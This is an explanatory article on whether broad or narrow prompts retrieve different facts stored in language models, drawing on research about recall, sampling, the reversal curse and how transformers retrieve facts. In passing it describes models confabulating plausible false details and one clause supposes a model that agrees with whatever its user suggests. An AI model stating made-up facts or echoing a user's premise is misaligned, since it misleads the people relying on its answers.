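# Do vague and specific prompts draw different stored knowledge from language models?

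## Stored facts, prompts and answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many factual questions from what they learned in training, without looking anything up. How much of that knowledge appears in an answer depends partly on how the question is worded. A broad prompt such as "Tell me about the early days of Oasis" leaves open which facts to include, while a narrow one such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" asks for a single fact. People often notice that the answer to the narrow question contains a detail missing from the answer to the broad one, and conclude that the model had the detail stored all along.

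Testing that conclusion requires a fairly exact idea of where a model stores facts and what a prompt does to them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) study how reliably models recall the facts they store, using WikiProfile, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia. One fact they use as an example is that the rock band Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at the Boardwalk, a club in their home city of Manchester.

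### How a fact gets into the weights and out again

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "Oasis played their first gig at the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

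The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text in turn. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.01 in the sentence about the Boardwalk, the penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and after enough adjustments "Boardwalk" may become the likely continuation.

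A fact is stored in a network's weights only in the rough sense that the weights make the right words likely in some contexts. There is no entry for Oasis to look up, as there would be in a database. Researchers do look for stored facts inside the network, but Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question how reliable those methods are, and they test for a stored fact by examining the model's outputs.

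A prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers. It leaves the weights alone. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes only the context and the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. In a transformer, the most widely used type of network, each token passes through a stack of layers, and the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token is a hidden state. From the last hidden state the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

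P(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

Here u_w is the logit of token w, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Sampling picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top candidates.

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example of this using a four-word vocabulary with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The table below assigns their numbers to four music venues. This pairing is invented and treats each venue's name as a single token.

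| Venue | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| The Haçienda | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| The International | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| King Tut's Wah Wah Hut | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At temperature 1, this model gives the correct venue, the Boardwalk, in 44% of its answers, so someone who asks eight times has about a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. At temperature 0.1, the same weights and the same prompt give the correct answer 95% of the time. So if a user gets a wrong answer, rewords the question and gets a right one, the rewording may not have caused the change.

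Prompts matter because they change which tokens are likely to come next. "Where did Oasis play their first show?" makes the names of venues likely almost at once. After "Tell me about the early days of Oasis", the answer is more likely to open with the Gallagher brothers. Each token the model generates joins the context for the next, so an answer that opens with the brothers tends to continue from there, perhaps to the record deal and the first album. The name of the venue, the Boardwalk, only becomes likely if the answer reaches the first show.

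### The same fact encoded, recalled, recognised, inferred, guessed and confabulated

A reply of "the Boardwalk" could come about in quite different ways, and some of them require no stored fact at all.

A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce that fact in at least one favourable context. Calderon and colleagues take the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact, cut it off just before the answer, and have the model complete the sentence. The passage is probably close to text in the model's training data, and the part given to the model does not contain the answer. A correct completion is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, while an incorrect one is weaker evidence that they don't, since some other context might have worked.

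Recall is more demanding. The model must produce an encoded fact in answer to a question that does not contain it, such as answering "Where did Oasis play their first show?" with "the Boardwalk", without the surrounding passage. A model that can complete the passage may still fail to answer the question. Sometimes it succeeds only with thinking, which is text the model generates before its final answer. For example, it might first write out what it has stored about the band's early years in Manchester, which makes "Boardwalk" more likely to follow. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the same research, compare a fact that the model never encoded to an empty shelf, and a fact that it encoded but cannot recall to a lost key.

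For recognition, the prompt lists the Boardwalk, the Haçienda, the International and King Tut's, and the model must choose which of them hosted the first gig. It no longer has to produce the name, only rank it above three others, and a random pick would be right a quarter of the time. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompts that list the possible answers generally tend to perform better, which is another reason not to treat a correct choice here as recall.

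The model might also infer the answer. Calderon and colleagues sketch how it could do this: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, and the Boardwalk put on early gigs by new bands, so the first show was probably there. The weights may store each premise but not the conclusion. This reasoning is fairly loose, because the same steps would lead to the Haçienda or the International, which were also Manchester venues where bands played in those years.

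Because of that looseness, there is no sharp line between inference and guessing. A model that holds little more than "Manchester band, small local club" might spread its probability evenly over five clubs, and it would then name the Boardwalk in a fifth of its answers. Calderon and Yona classify both multi-step reasoning and educated guesses as "inference without encoding", which seems sensible since readers can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Sampling repeatedly helps somewhat. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that gives the same wrong venue in all eight samples, and then, once thinking makes its answers more varied, gives the right venue in two of eight. The model can now produce the right answer, but if it had recalled the fact, one would expect it to settle on that answer.

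A confabulation is a fluent, specific answer that a model states as fact although no stored fact supports it. Suppose a model replies that Oasis made their debut at the Haçienda on 3 October 1991, supporting Inspiral Carpets. This is plausible but false, because they first played at the Boardwalk, at the bottom of the bill below the Catchmen and Sweet Jesus. Other wrong answers may come from attaching a real fact to the wrong question. A model that names King Tut's in Glasgow, for example, may be drawing on the fact that Oasis played there in May 1993, the night Alan McGee of Creation Records discovered them. Right answers can also contain confabulated details. "The Boardwalk, on 3 October 1991" gives the correct club with a made-up date, and a grader who checks only the club will mark it correct.

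### Three readings of "it knew all along"

A user might ask a language model about the early days of Oasis and get an answer about the Gallaghers, Creation Records and *Definitely Maybe*. If the user then asks which Manchester club hosted the band's first gig, the model gives the answer as the Boardwalk. The everyday form of the claim is that the model had stored this fact all along, but it took a specific question to retrieve it.

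The claim is partly right, because the second question did not add anything to the weights. But the name could have come from the wording of the question or from luck. Even if it came from the weights, that would not show that the first question had failed to retrieve it. The claim does not distinguish between three readings that predict different results.

On the access reading, the narrow question lets the model reach a fact that it cannot reach from the broad one. The weights store the fact about the Boardwalk, but the broad question never makes the name likely, even at the point in the answer where it belongs. The narrow question contains a cue, meaning anything in the prompt that helps the model reach a fact without stating it. People usually have this reading in mind when they talk about knowledge hidden in a model.

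Vague and specific prompts are analogous to two tests of human memory. In free recall, people list whatever they can remember of what they studied, in any order and without hints. In cued recall, they get a hint and often produce an item they had missed. This is only an analogy, and Calderon and colleagues, who draw similar parallels, do not claim that language models work by human-like processes.

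The selection reading is often more plausible for everyday examples: the model omits the fact because the broad question doesn't require it. Most short accounts of the early days of Oasis will leave out the name of a club because there is so much else to write about. The chance that a broad answer names the Boardwalk is the chance that it mentions the first gig, multiplied by the chance that it then gives the right venue. If those chances are 5% and 95%, just under 5% of broad answers will include the name, even though the model recalls it almost every time the first gig comes up. The chance of mentioning the gig also depends on things unrelated to memory, such as the length of the answer. Chat products usually add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin quote the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which calls for concise responses to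 very simple questions and thorough responses to complex and open-ended ones. Changing the instruction about length could lead the model to name the Boardwalk without changing what it can recall.

On the leakage reading, the narrow question supplied the answer or made it guessable. "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk?" contains the whole fact, so a model that tends to agree with its user will get it right even if it hasn't stored the fact. "Which Manchester club hosted the first Oasis gig?" gives away less, but it narrows the answer to a fairly short list of venues. A user who already has the answer in mind can easily include such hints without noticing.

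The readings come apart in results like these:

| Test | Access | Selection | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad answers that do get as far as the first gig | Wrong venue, or none | The Boardwalk | Wrong venue, or none, apart from lucky guesses |
| The narrow question without its giveaway words | The Boardwalk, if a useful cue remains | The Boardwalk | Right about as often as a guess |
| Similar narrow questions about facts the model has not encoded | Right about as often as a guess | Right about as often as a guess | Right about as often as before |

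Naming Manchester in a question about Oasis's first venue may act as a cue, by bringing the context closer to the passage from which the model learned the fact. It also shortens the list of candidates if the model is guessing. The Oasis answer alone can't separate these two effects, but asking the same kind of question about bands whose first venue the model has not encoded can help. If naming the city raises the score just as much for those bands, the improvement comes from the shorter list.

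## What changes when a question is made narrower

Unlike "Tell me about the early days of Oasis", the question "Which Manchester club hosted the first Oasis gig?" asks for one fact, specifies a club rather than a city, and mentions Manchester. If a model names the Boardwalk only in reply to the narrow question, any of these differences could be the cause, so a useful test changes one at a time.

People call a prompt "more specific" after at least four kinds of change:

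| Change | Less specific | More specific |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller scope | Tell me about the early days of Oasis. | Where did Oasis play their first show? |
| Finer grain of answer | In what year did Oasis play their first show? | On what date did Oasis play their first show? |
| More background | Where did Oasis play their first show? | Liam Gallagher joined a band called the Rain, which renamed itself Oasis in 1991. Where did Oasis play their first show? |
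| More technical or detailed wording | At what venue did Oasis play their first show? | At what venue did Oasis give their debut concert performance? |

Only a change of scope turns a broad question into a narrow one. The grain of an answer is how precise it is. "1991" and "14 August 1991" both correctly date the first show, but the full date is finer. Background adds information to the prompt without changing what the question asks for. It can be a single sentence, as here, or a passage, like the Wikipedia text that Calderon and colleagues put before a missing answer. A change of wording should preserve the meaning but often doesn't, and even a faithful paraphrase can change a model's answers. Replacing "where" with "at what venue" also changes the grain, because "in Manchester" answers "where" but doesn't name a venue.

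### Facts that a short biography leaves out

Suppose a model can state 40 facts about a novelist (the numbers are invented). A user asks for a short biography, which has room for about ten facts, and gets ten. The user then asks a narrow question about each of the other 30 and gets 30 correct answers. The model would have left 30 facts out of the biography whichever ten it chose, so their absence doesn't show that the narrow questions drew on knowledge the broad request couldn't reach.

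One way to check is to ask for the biography repeatedly, in a fresh conversation each time and at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. If fact i appears in a biography with probability p_i, the expected number of different facts after k biographies is

E(k) = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

If the model picks its ten facts at random, every p_i is 0.25. A more realistic model might always include the same six facts, including her birthplace and best-known book, and choose the other four at random from the remaining 34. Each of those 34 then has a probability of 4/34, or about 0.12.

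| Biographies | Facts seen if all are equally likely | Facts seen if six always appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 27.5 |
| 16 | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| 32 | 40.0 | 39.4 |

Most of the "hidden" facts eventually turn up if the user keeps asking the original broad question, but a few repetitions may not be enough. A fact that appears in 1% of biographies has a 92% chance of being absent from the first eight, and the user would need about 300 biographies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

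Suppose a model gives ten facts in a biography and another 30 in answer to narrow questions. The user can quickly test whether the biography left out facts the model could have given by asking for more without pointing to any missing fact. The prompt could request a longer biography, ask "What else?", or ask for a list of 40 facts. If the list contains the original ten and 24 of the other 30, then those 24 were missing from the biography because of selection. The narrow questions may have made a difference only for the remaining six, which need further tests. Someone also has to check the list against a reference, since a model that runs out of facts may produce false ones.

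Longer answers also tend to be slightly less accurate. In the biographies examined in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), factual precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, though, a 500-word biography still contains about 4.8 times as many correct facts as a 100-word one. Near the end of a long list, a model might nevertheless get a fact wrong that it would have got right if asked about it alone.

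### The same fact asked alone and in a longer request

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared short and long questions about the same facts on 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, they had o3-mini write five short questions and one long request covering the same five facts. One long request was to discuss the Punic Wars, including when the first war occurred, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general in the second war was, and what he crossed Italy with. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the short questions one at a time and each long request in a single response. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

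The long request names every fact it wants, so a missing fact can't be explained by a failure to ask for it. The experiment therefore doesn't represent open requests such as "write a short biography" well, but it is a good test for effects other than selection. It found one such effect, as all but the two smallest models got more facts right when they answered the questions separately. Most still scored only 30–50% in either format.

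For nearly every model, 73–78% of the facts received the same mark whether asked about alone or in the long request, and more facts were wrong both times than right both times. The other facts changed in both directions. For example, using figures from within the reported ranges, a model that gets 45% of facts right alone and 40% right in the long request, with the same mark on 75% of them, must get 15% right only when asked alone and 10% right only in the long request. The 10% suggests that much of the switching is ordinary variation between prompts, though a user who noticed only the 15% would conclude that narrow questions unlock knowledge.

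Accuracy in the long responses also fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The models got the next fact right 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model, and that early successes and errors affect later answers.

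Other explanations are possible. A model that knows a topic well will produce runs of correct answers anyway, and o3-mini may have tended to ask for the most obvious facts first. The two formats also don't always ask quite the same question. In the Punic Wars example, the last short question names Hannibal when it asks what he crossed Italy with, but the long request says only "he", so a model that names the wrong general earlier in its answer may get the elephants wrong too. A cleaner comparison would keep the wording identical and shuffle the order of the five facts.

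The researchers also switched off components of four small Qwen models, one at a time, to find which ones each answer depended on, then compared the components behind the short and long answers. The overlap (components used in both answers divided by those used in either) averaged 0.316 when both answers were correct and 0.272 when only one was. A simple classifier using six such measures could tell these two cases apart with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This fits the access reading, in which the surrounding request can affect whether a model retrieves a fact. But when only one answer is correct, the two answers usually contain different words, and that alone could reduce the overlap.

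### Finer answers to the same question

Sometimes a more specific prompt gets a finer version of an answer that the model was already giving. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied this in early language models by comparing the probabilities of a finer and a coarser way to complete a sentence, such as "Ontario" and "Canada" for "Toronto is located in ___". Across more than 20,000 items, the models gave the finer answer the higher probability about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Since both answers are true, a model that gives "Canada" the higher probability may well have stored "Ontario" too.

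Changing the prompt to "Toronto is located in the province of ___" makes the finer answer more likely, but whoever writes it has to know that Toronto is in a province. The word "province" also rules out Canada and every city as answers. Huang and colleagues looked for prompts that would signal the desired grain without revealing so much about the answer. Adding "which is located in ___" after the blank raised the share of birthplace items on which the model RoBERTa-Large ranked the finer answer higher from 42% to 89%. The addition had no effect on GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right and so fills the blank before it reaches the extra words. Showing GPT-2 ten examples with fine-grained answers beforehand raised its share from 60% to 81%.

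Adding the clause after the blank changed which answers the models preferred but left their overall correctness about the same, with little sign that they could access more facts. This fits the selection reading, applied here to how specific an answer is rather than which facts it includes.

More recent work deals with the opposite problem, models that give more specific answers than they can support. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models when and where prominent people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, a small model from Mistral, got 38% of the dates right. When the researchers cut its answers down to the year, its accuracy rose to 75%. In many cases, the model had the right year but the wrong day or month. Part of the rise comes from the grading, which marks a full date as wrong if the reference gives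 only a year.

A correct year is worth less than a correct date, and Ellinger and Groh put a number on the difference. They start from a window of 1,000 years. Narrowing it to one year cuts the possibilities by a factor of 1,000, while narrowing it to one day cuts them by a factor of 365,000. On a logarithmic scale, the year therefore carries

ln(1,000) / ln(365,000) ≈ 0.54

of the information in the full date. A correct full date scores 1, a correct year scores 0.54, an admission of ignorance scores 0 and any wrong answer scores −1. If the full date is right with probability p and the year with probability q, the expected scores are 2p − 1 and 1.54q − 1, so the full date is the better answer only when p is more than about 0.77q. With q at 0.75, p would have to exceed about 0.58. Ministral's 38% is well short of that, so on average it would score better by stating only the year.

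Instructions don't easily get a model to give a coarser answer when it is uncertain of the details. A prompt that asked for the finest reliable answer, and a coarser one where details were uncertain, raised accuracy on dates by only one percentage point for Ministral and by seven for Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in the study. To find out how fine an answer each model could support, Ellinger and Groh asked every question 20 times and kept the finest answer on which at least 16 replies agreed. For example, 20 replies might give several different birthdays for Einstein but all put his birth in 1879. Such agreement shows which answers a model produces reliably, but those answers can still be false.

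Anyone comparing a broad answer with a narrow one has to grade both at the same level of detail. If the broad answer says that Oasis first played in 1991 and the narrow one gives 14 August 1991, the narrow question has added the day and month. If the narrow answer is 3 October 1991, the year is still right, but the added day and month are wrong.

Adding detail to an answer doesn't always make it finer-grained. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence saying that a skateboarder won a competition. Adding that he set a new record makes the sentence more informative but leaves "skateboarder" just as coarse, while naming him as Tony Hawk would make it finer. The researchers built an automatic measure of grain and applied it to 16,689 questions from four existing test sets. Models did worse on sets with finer reference answers, with average accuracy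 ranging from 5% on the finest set to 43% on the coarsest. The sets differ in other ways too (the coarsest asks about common misconceptions), so grain is probably only part of the reason. Still, the result suggests that a more specific question will often be harder, even though it contains more helpful information.

### Technical wording and added detail

Prompting guides often recommend precise vocabulary. Schreiter (2024), in *Prompt Engineering*, tested the effect of replacing a third, two-thirds or all of the replaceable nouns or verbs in a question with words of low, medium or high specificity. The replacements came from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The questions came from the standard tests MMLU (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (multi-step school arithmetic).

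For each of four models, Schreiter correlated accuracy with the average specificity of the nouns or verbs. Five of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, and all five were negative, meaning accuracy fell as specificity rose. Four of the five involved verbs, including three from the arithmetic problems, where the correlations were −0.78, −0.87 and −0.89 for three of the four models. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24, so the loss for verbs in reasoning tasks looks real, but each correlation rests on only ten averages.

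It is less clear that specificity caused the loss. Replacing all the nouns in a question with *less* specific ones also lowered accuracy, and caused the largest drop in the noun tests, about 0.15 for Mistral Large 2. The replacements included broader and narrower terms as well as true synonyms, so "dog" could become "poodle", which changes the question. The model that chose between senses of a word, such as a biological cell and a prison cell, was right only 79% of the time in a check. Some of the loss probably came from questions that no longer made sense.

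Schreiter also reports that the models do best within a certain range of specificity. This conclusion is based on the number of correct answers at each level, which will tend to be highest where there are the most questions, whatever the success rate. The thesis gives no good reason to expect technical vocabulary to bring out more knowledge, and some reason to avoid rewording a question unnecessarily.

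In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) found a much larger benefit from detail, but in a different kind of test. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning problems and rewrote each one at two vaguer levels, with instructions to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". The average length fell from 124 tokens to 57. GPT-4 and o3-mini then tried every version with four prompting strategies: the plain problem, a request to think step by step, a request to plan before solving, and a majority vote over five attempts.

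| Strategy | GPT-4, vague | GPT-4, detailed | o3-mini, vague | o3-mini, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain problem | 60% | 83% | 34% | 68% |
| Step by step | 72% | 90% | 45% | 78% |
| Plan, then solve | 69% | 88% | 42% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 91% | 50% | 81% |

The effect of detail is the difference between the vague and detailed scores within a row. Kim compares o3-mini's 34% on plain, vague problems with its 81% on detailed problems with a majority vote, but this 47-point gap combines the effects of detail and voting. When the problem is plain in both cases, detail adds 34 points. Across the four strategies, it adds 31 to 34 points for o3-mini and 16 to 23 for GPT-4.

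These gains are weak evidence about stored facts. The experiment tests reasoning, and a detailed arithmetic problem may contain numbers or conditions that the vague version omits. Without them, the problem may have no single right answer, however much the model knows. Nobody checked the problems by hand, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. The differences between categories fit this explanation. Detail added 47 points in mathematics, 36 in logic puzzles and 29 in questions about code, all of which depend on exact conditions. It added only 8 points, or about half a problem out of six, in commonsense inference, the category that relies most on what a model already knows about the world.

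## Why a stored fact can answer to one cue and not another

When a model names the Boardwalk in answer to one question but not another, outsiders can rarely check how it learned the fact, because most AI companies don't publish their training data. Some researchers get around this by training small models on text they have written themselves. They know which facts the text contains, and in what words and order, so they can see which questions draw out each fact.

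### Biographies of people who don't exist

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, using about 50 templates for each kind of sentence. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then covers her early years in Princeton, her studies at MIT and her job at Meta. In the basic version, each person has a single biography, and the facts always come in the same order.

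The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies, going through them 540 times. They then trained it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The second stage taught the model how to answer such questions, so its mistakes on the test can't be due to an unfamiliar format.

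Given a biography up to the point where a fact appears, the model predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It scored 33% on birth dates, which come straight after the name in every biography, and averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

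The model has encoded these facts but mostly can't retrieve them when asked directly. Given the opening words of Anya's biography, it would probably reproduce the rest, including her employer, but it usually fails when asked only for her employer. This is almost the opposite of the everyday claim about narrow questions.

Changing the training text made a large difference:

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
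|---|---|
| One biography, facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, standard order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had processed the person's name. The first model seems to have tied "Meta" to all the text before it, including the birth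 date and the university, whereas the second seems to have tied it to "Anya Briar Forger", the only part of the biography that a question about her employer supplies.

Because Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training text, they could show that varying it improves recall. The text about a particular person doesn't always have to vary, though. When the training text mixed the biographies with questions about half the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography each. Adding varied biographies for some people, whom the researchers call celebrities, also improved recall for people with only one. A model trained on the web, which describes many famous people in many ways, may therefore be able to recall some facts that appeared in its training text in only one form.

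### Facts learned in one direction

A fact can be paraphrased many times with the same part always coming first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

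When the test question followed the order used in training, the largest model got 50.0% right for facts learned name first and 96.7% for facts learned description first. When the question reversed the order, those scores fell to 0.0% and 0.1%. For facts learned name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so asking the reversed question many times wouldn't have helped. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem isn't a lack of logic.

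Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked to name the child of those parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This is weaker evidence, since the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

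The way models learn from text offers a plausible explanation. For the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", the training penalty is a sum with one term for each token. The term that teaches the venue is

−ln P(Boardwalk | Oasis played their first gig at the)

The reversed question depends on a different probability:

P(Oasis | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?)

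No term in the sum contains this second probability. In principle, Bayes' rule connects the two directions, but nothing makes the network apply it. Training makes "Boardwalk" likely by changing what the network computes from "Oasis", and it need not change what the network computes from "Boardwalk". Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation. Longer articles complicate the explanation, because "Oasis" will usually appear again after "Boardwalk". But the model can then predict "Oasis" by copying it from earlier in the article, so it may learn little about the connection with the club.

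Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested part of this explanation by changing what models had to predict. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on reversed questions was still close to 0%, including for Gemma-3 4B, a fairly recent Google model. They then hid some words in each training sentence and had the models fill them in. On Berglund's invented celebrities, this raised accuracy to 45% for Gemma and 86% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in the original fact, accuracy fell to 0% for both. Models seem to need practice predicting the name from the rest of the sentence.

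Even the models that learned to answer reversed questions may have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no linear relationship between them. They did not look for nonlinear relationships, which could still exist.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) lists several rival explanations and claims to overcome the problem by changing only the training data. If so, next-token training would not make the problem inevitable. Adding more data may not be enough, however. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare, and a rare fact may always appear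 in the same order.

A fair test also needs a question that actually reverses the fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce one. Other bands may have debuted at the Boardwalk, so "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" could have several correct answers. Adding "on 14 August 1991" makes the question a better test.

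### How a transformer retrieves a fact

The most influential account of what happens inside the network comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 incomplete sentences for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly.

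Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state:

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the contribution from attention and m_ℓ is the contribution from the feed-forward part. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can set one to zero and see what changes.

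On this account, when a model completes "Oasis played their first gig at the", the feed-forward parts of its early and middle layers add information associated with Oasis to the hidden state of the name's last token. This might include Manchester, the Gallaghers, Creation Records and the Boardwalk. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so this hidden state can't depend on the words that follow, and the same attributes are added whichever one the rest of the prompt calls for. Meanwhile, attention carries information from "played their first gig at" to the final token, "the", where the model predicts the next word. In later layers, attention at this final token draws on the hidden state of "Oasis" and picks out the Boardwalk.

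Some of this rests on interventions in the network, and some on interpretation of its hidden states:

| Step | What the interventions showed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's hidden state gathers attributes | Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward parts removed about 88% of the related words found there | That those words are a good guide to what the hidden state contains |
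| The rest of the sentence reaches the final token | Blocking this route lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45% | That the information passed along specifies which attribute to find |
| Attention picks out the answer | Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60% | That attention carries the answer itself, and not just material for working it out |

Geva and colleagues listed the words in a hidden state by running it through the calculation that normally turns the last hidden state into token scores. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". This is only an approximation, especially in early layers. They also found that in 68% of GPT-2's sentences, attention in at least one layer put the model's eventual answer at the top of the list. Before that step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so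 attention wasn't just passing on the most prominent word. The other 32% may involve a different mechanism.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, raise the scores of words associated with the subject whatever the question asks, while others raise the scores of many possible answers of the right type. For Oasis, the first group might raise "Manchester" and "Boardwalk" and the second might raise the names of venues, including "Boardwalk", which would then have the highest total. This suggests how a narrow question could help without reaching a stored link to Oasis, because the words "Manchester club" could raise "Boardwalk" through the second group alone. That fits the leakage reading.

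If the account is roughly right, recall could fail in several ways. One is when the question gives a detail and asks for the subject, such as which band made its debut at the Boardwalk on 14 August 1991. The early layers gather whatever the weights associate with "Boardwalk", and if training never taught the model to predict Oasis from the club, there may be nothing for later attention to pick out.

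A user might also ask where the band that recorded *Definitely Maybe* played its first gig. The question doesn't include the name "Oasis", and the model may identify the band only in later layers, after the layers that would have gathered its attributes. If the model writes "The band is Oasis" before answering, the name enters the context and passes through all the layers, from the first.

The model might also have linked the Boardwalk to the date rather than the band's name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model linked employers to the earlier text of a biography. It could then fail to answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" but correctly answer "Where did Oasis play on 14 August 1991?" The date would be acting as a cue, as the access reading predicts.

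By contrast, a model can leave the Boardwalk out of its answer to "Tell me about the early days of Oasis" without any step failing. The hidden state for "Oasis" may encode the club, but the prompt doesn't direct later attention to a venue.

The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J can't confirm these predictions, because Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers and so didn't see where recall goes wrong.

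### From training data to answers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how small models learn to retrieve facts during training on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. They tested each person's facts in wordings the model hadn't seen for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence wouldn't help.

The models quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible using those frequencies alone, without knowing anything about any individual. The models began to connect facts with names only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people.

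The researchers suspected that the models were using the plateau to learn the attention patterns needed for recall. To test this, they saved one model's attention patterns at different stages and imposed them on a new model during training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned the facts without stalling. Because the experiment changed attention directly, it is good evidence that the attention patterns for retrieving facts form before the model learns most of the facts. This may also help explain why training on celebrities improves recall for other people, since the model can reuse attention patterns learned from well-covered names.

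As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training data, they began to make confident but wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. They were still less confident about these people than about the ones they had seen. Training the models on a new group of people then damaged what they had already learned, mostly within the first few hundred steps. The attention patterns hardly changed, so Zucchet and colleagues think the new facts overwrote associations in the feed-forward layers. If so, some of the old facts were no longer in the weights, and no cue could have retrieved them.

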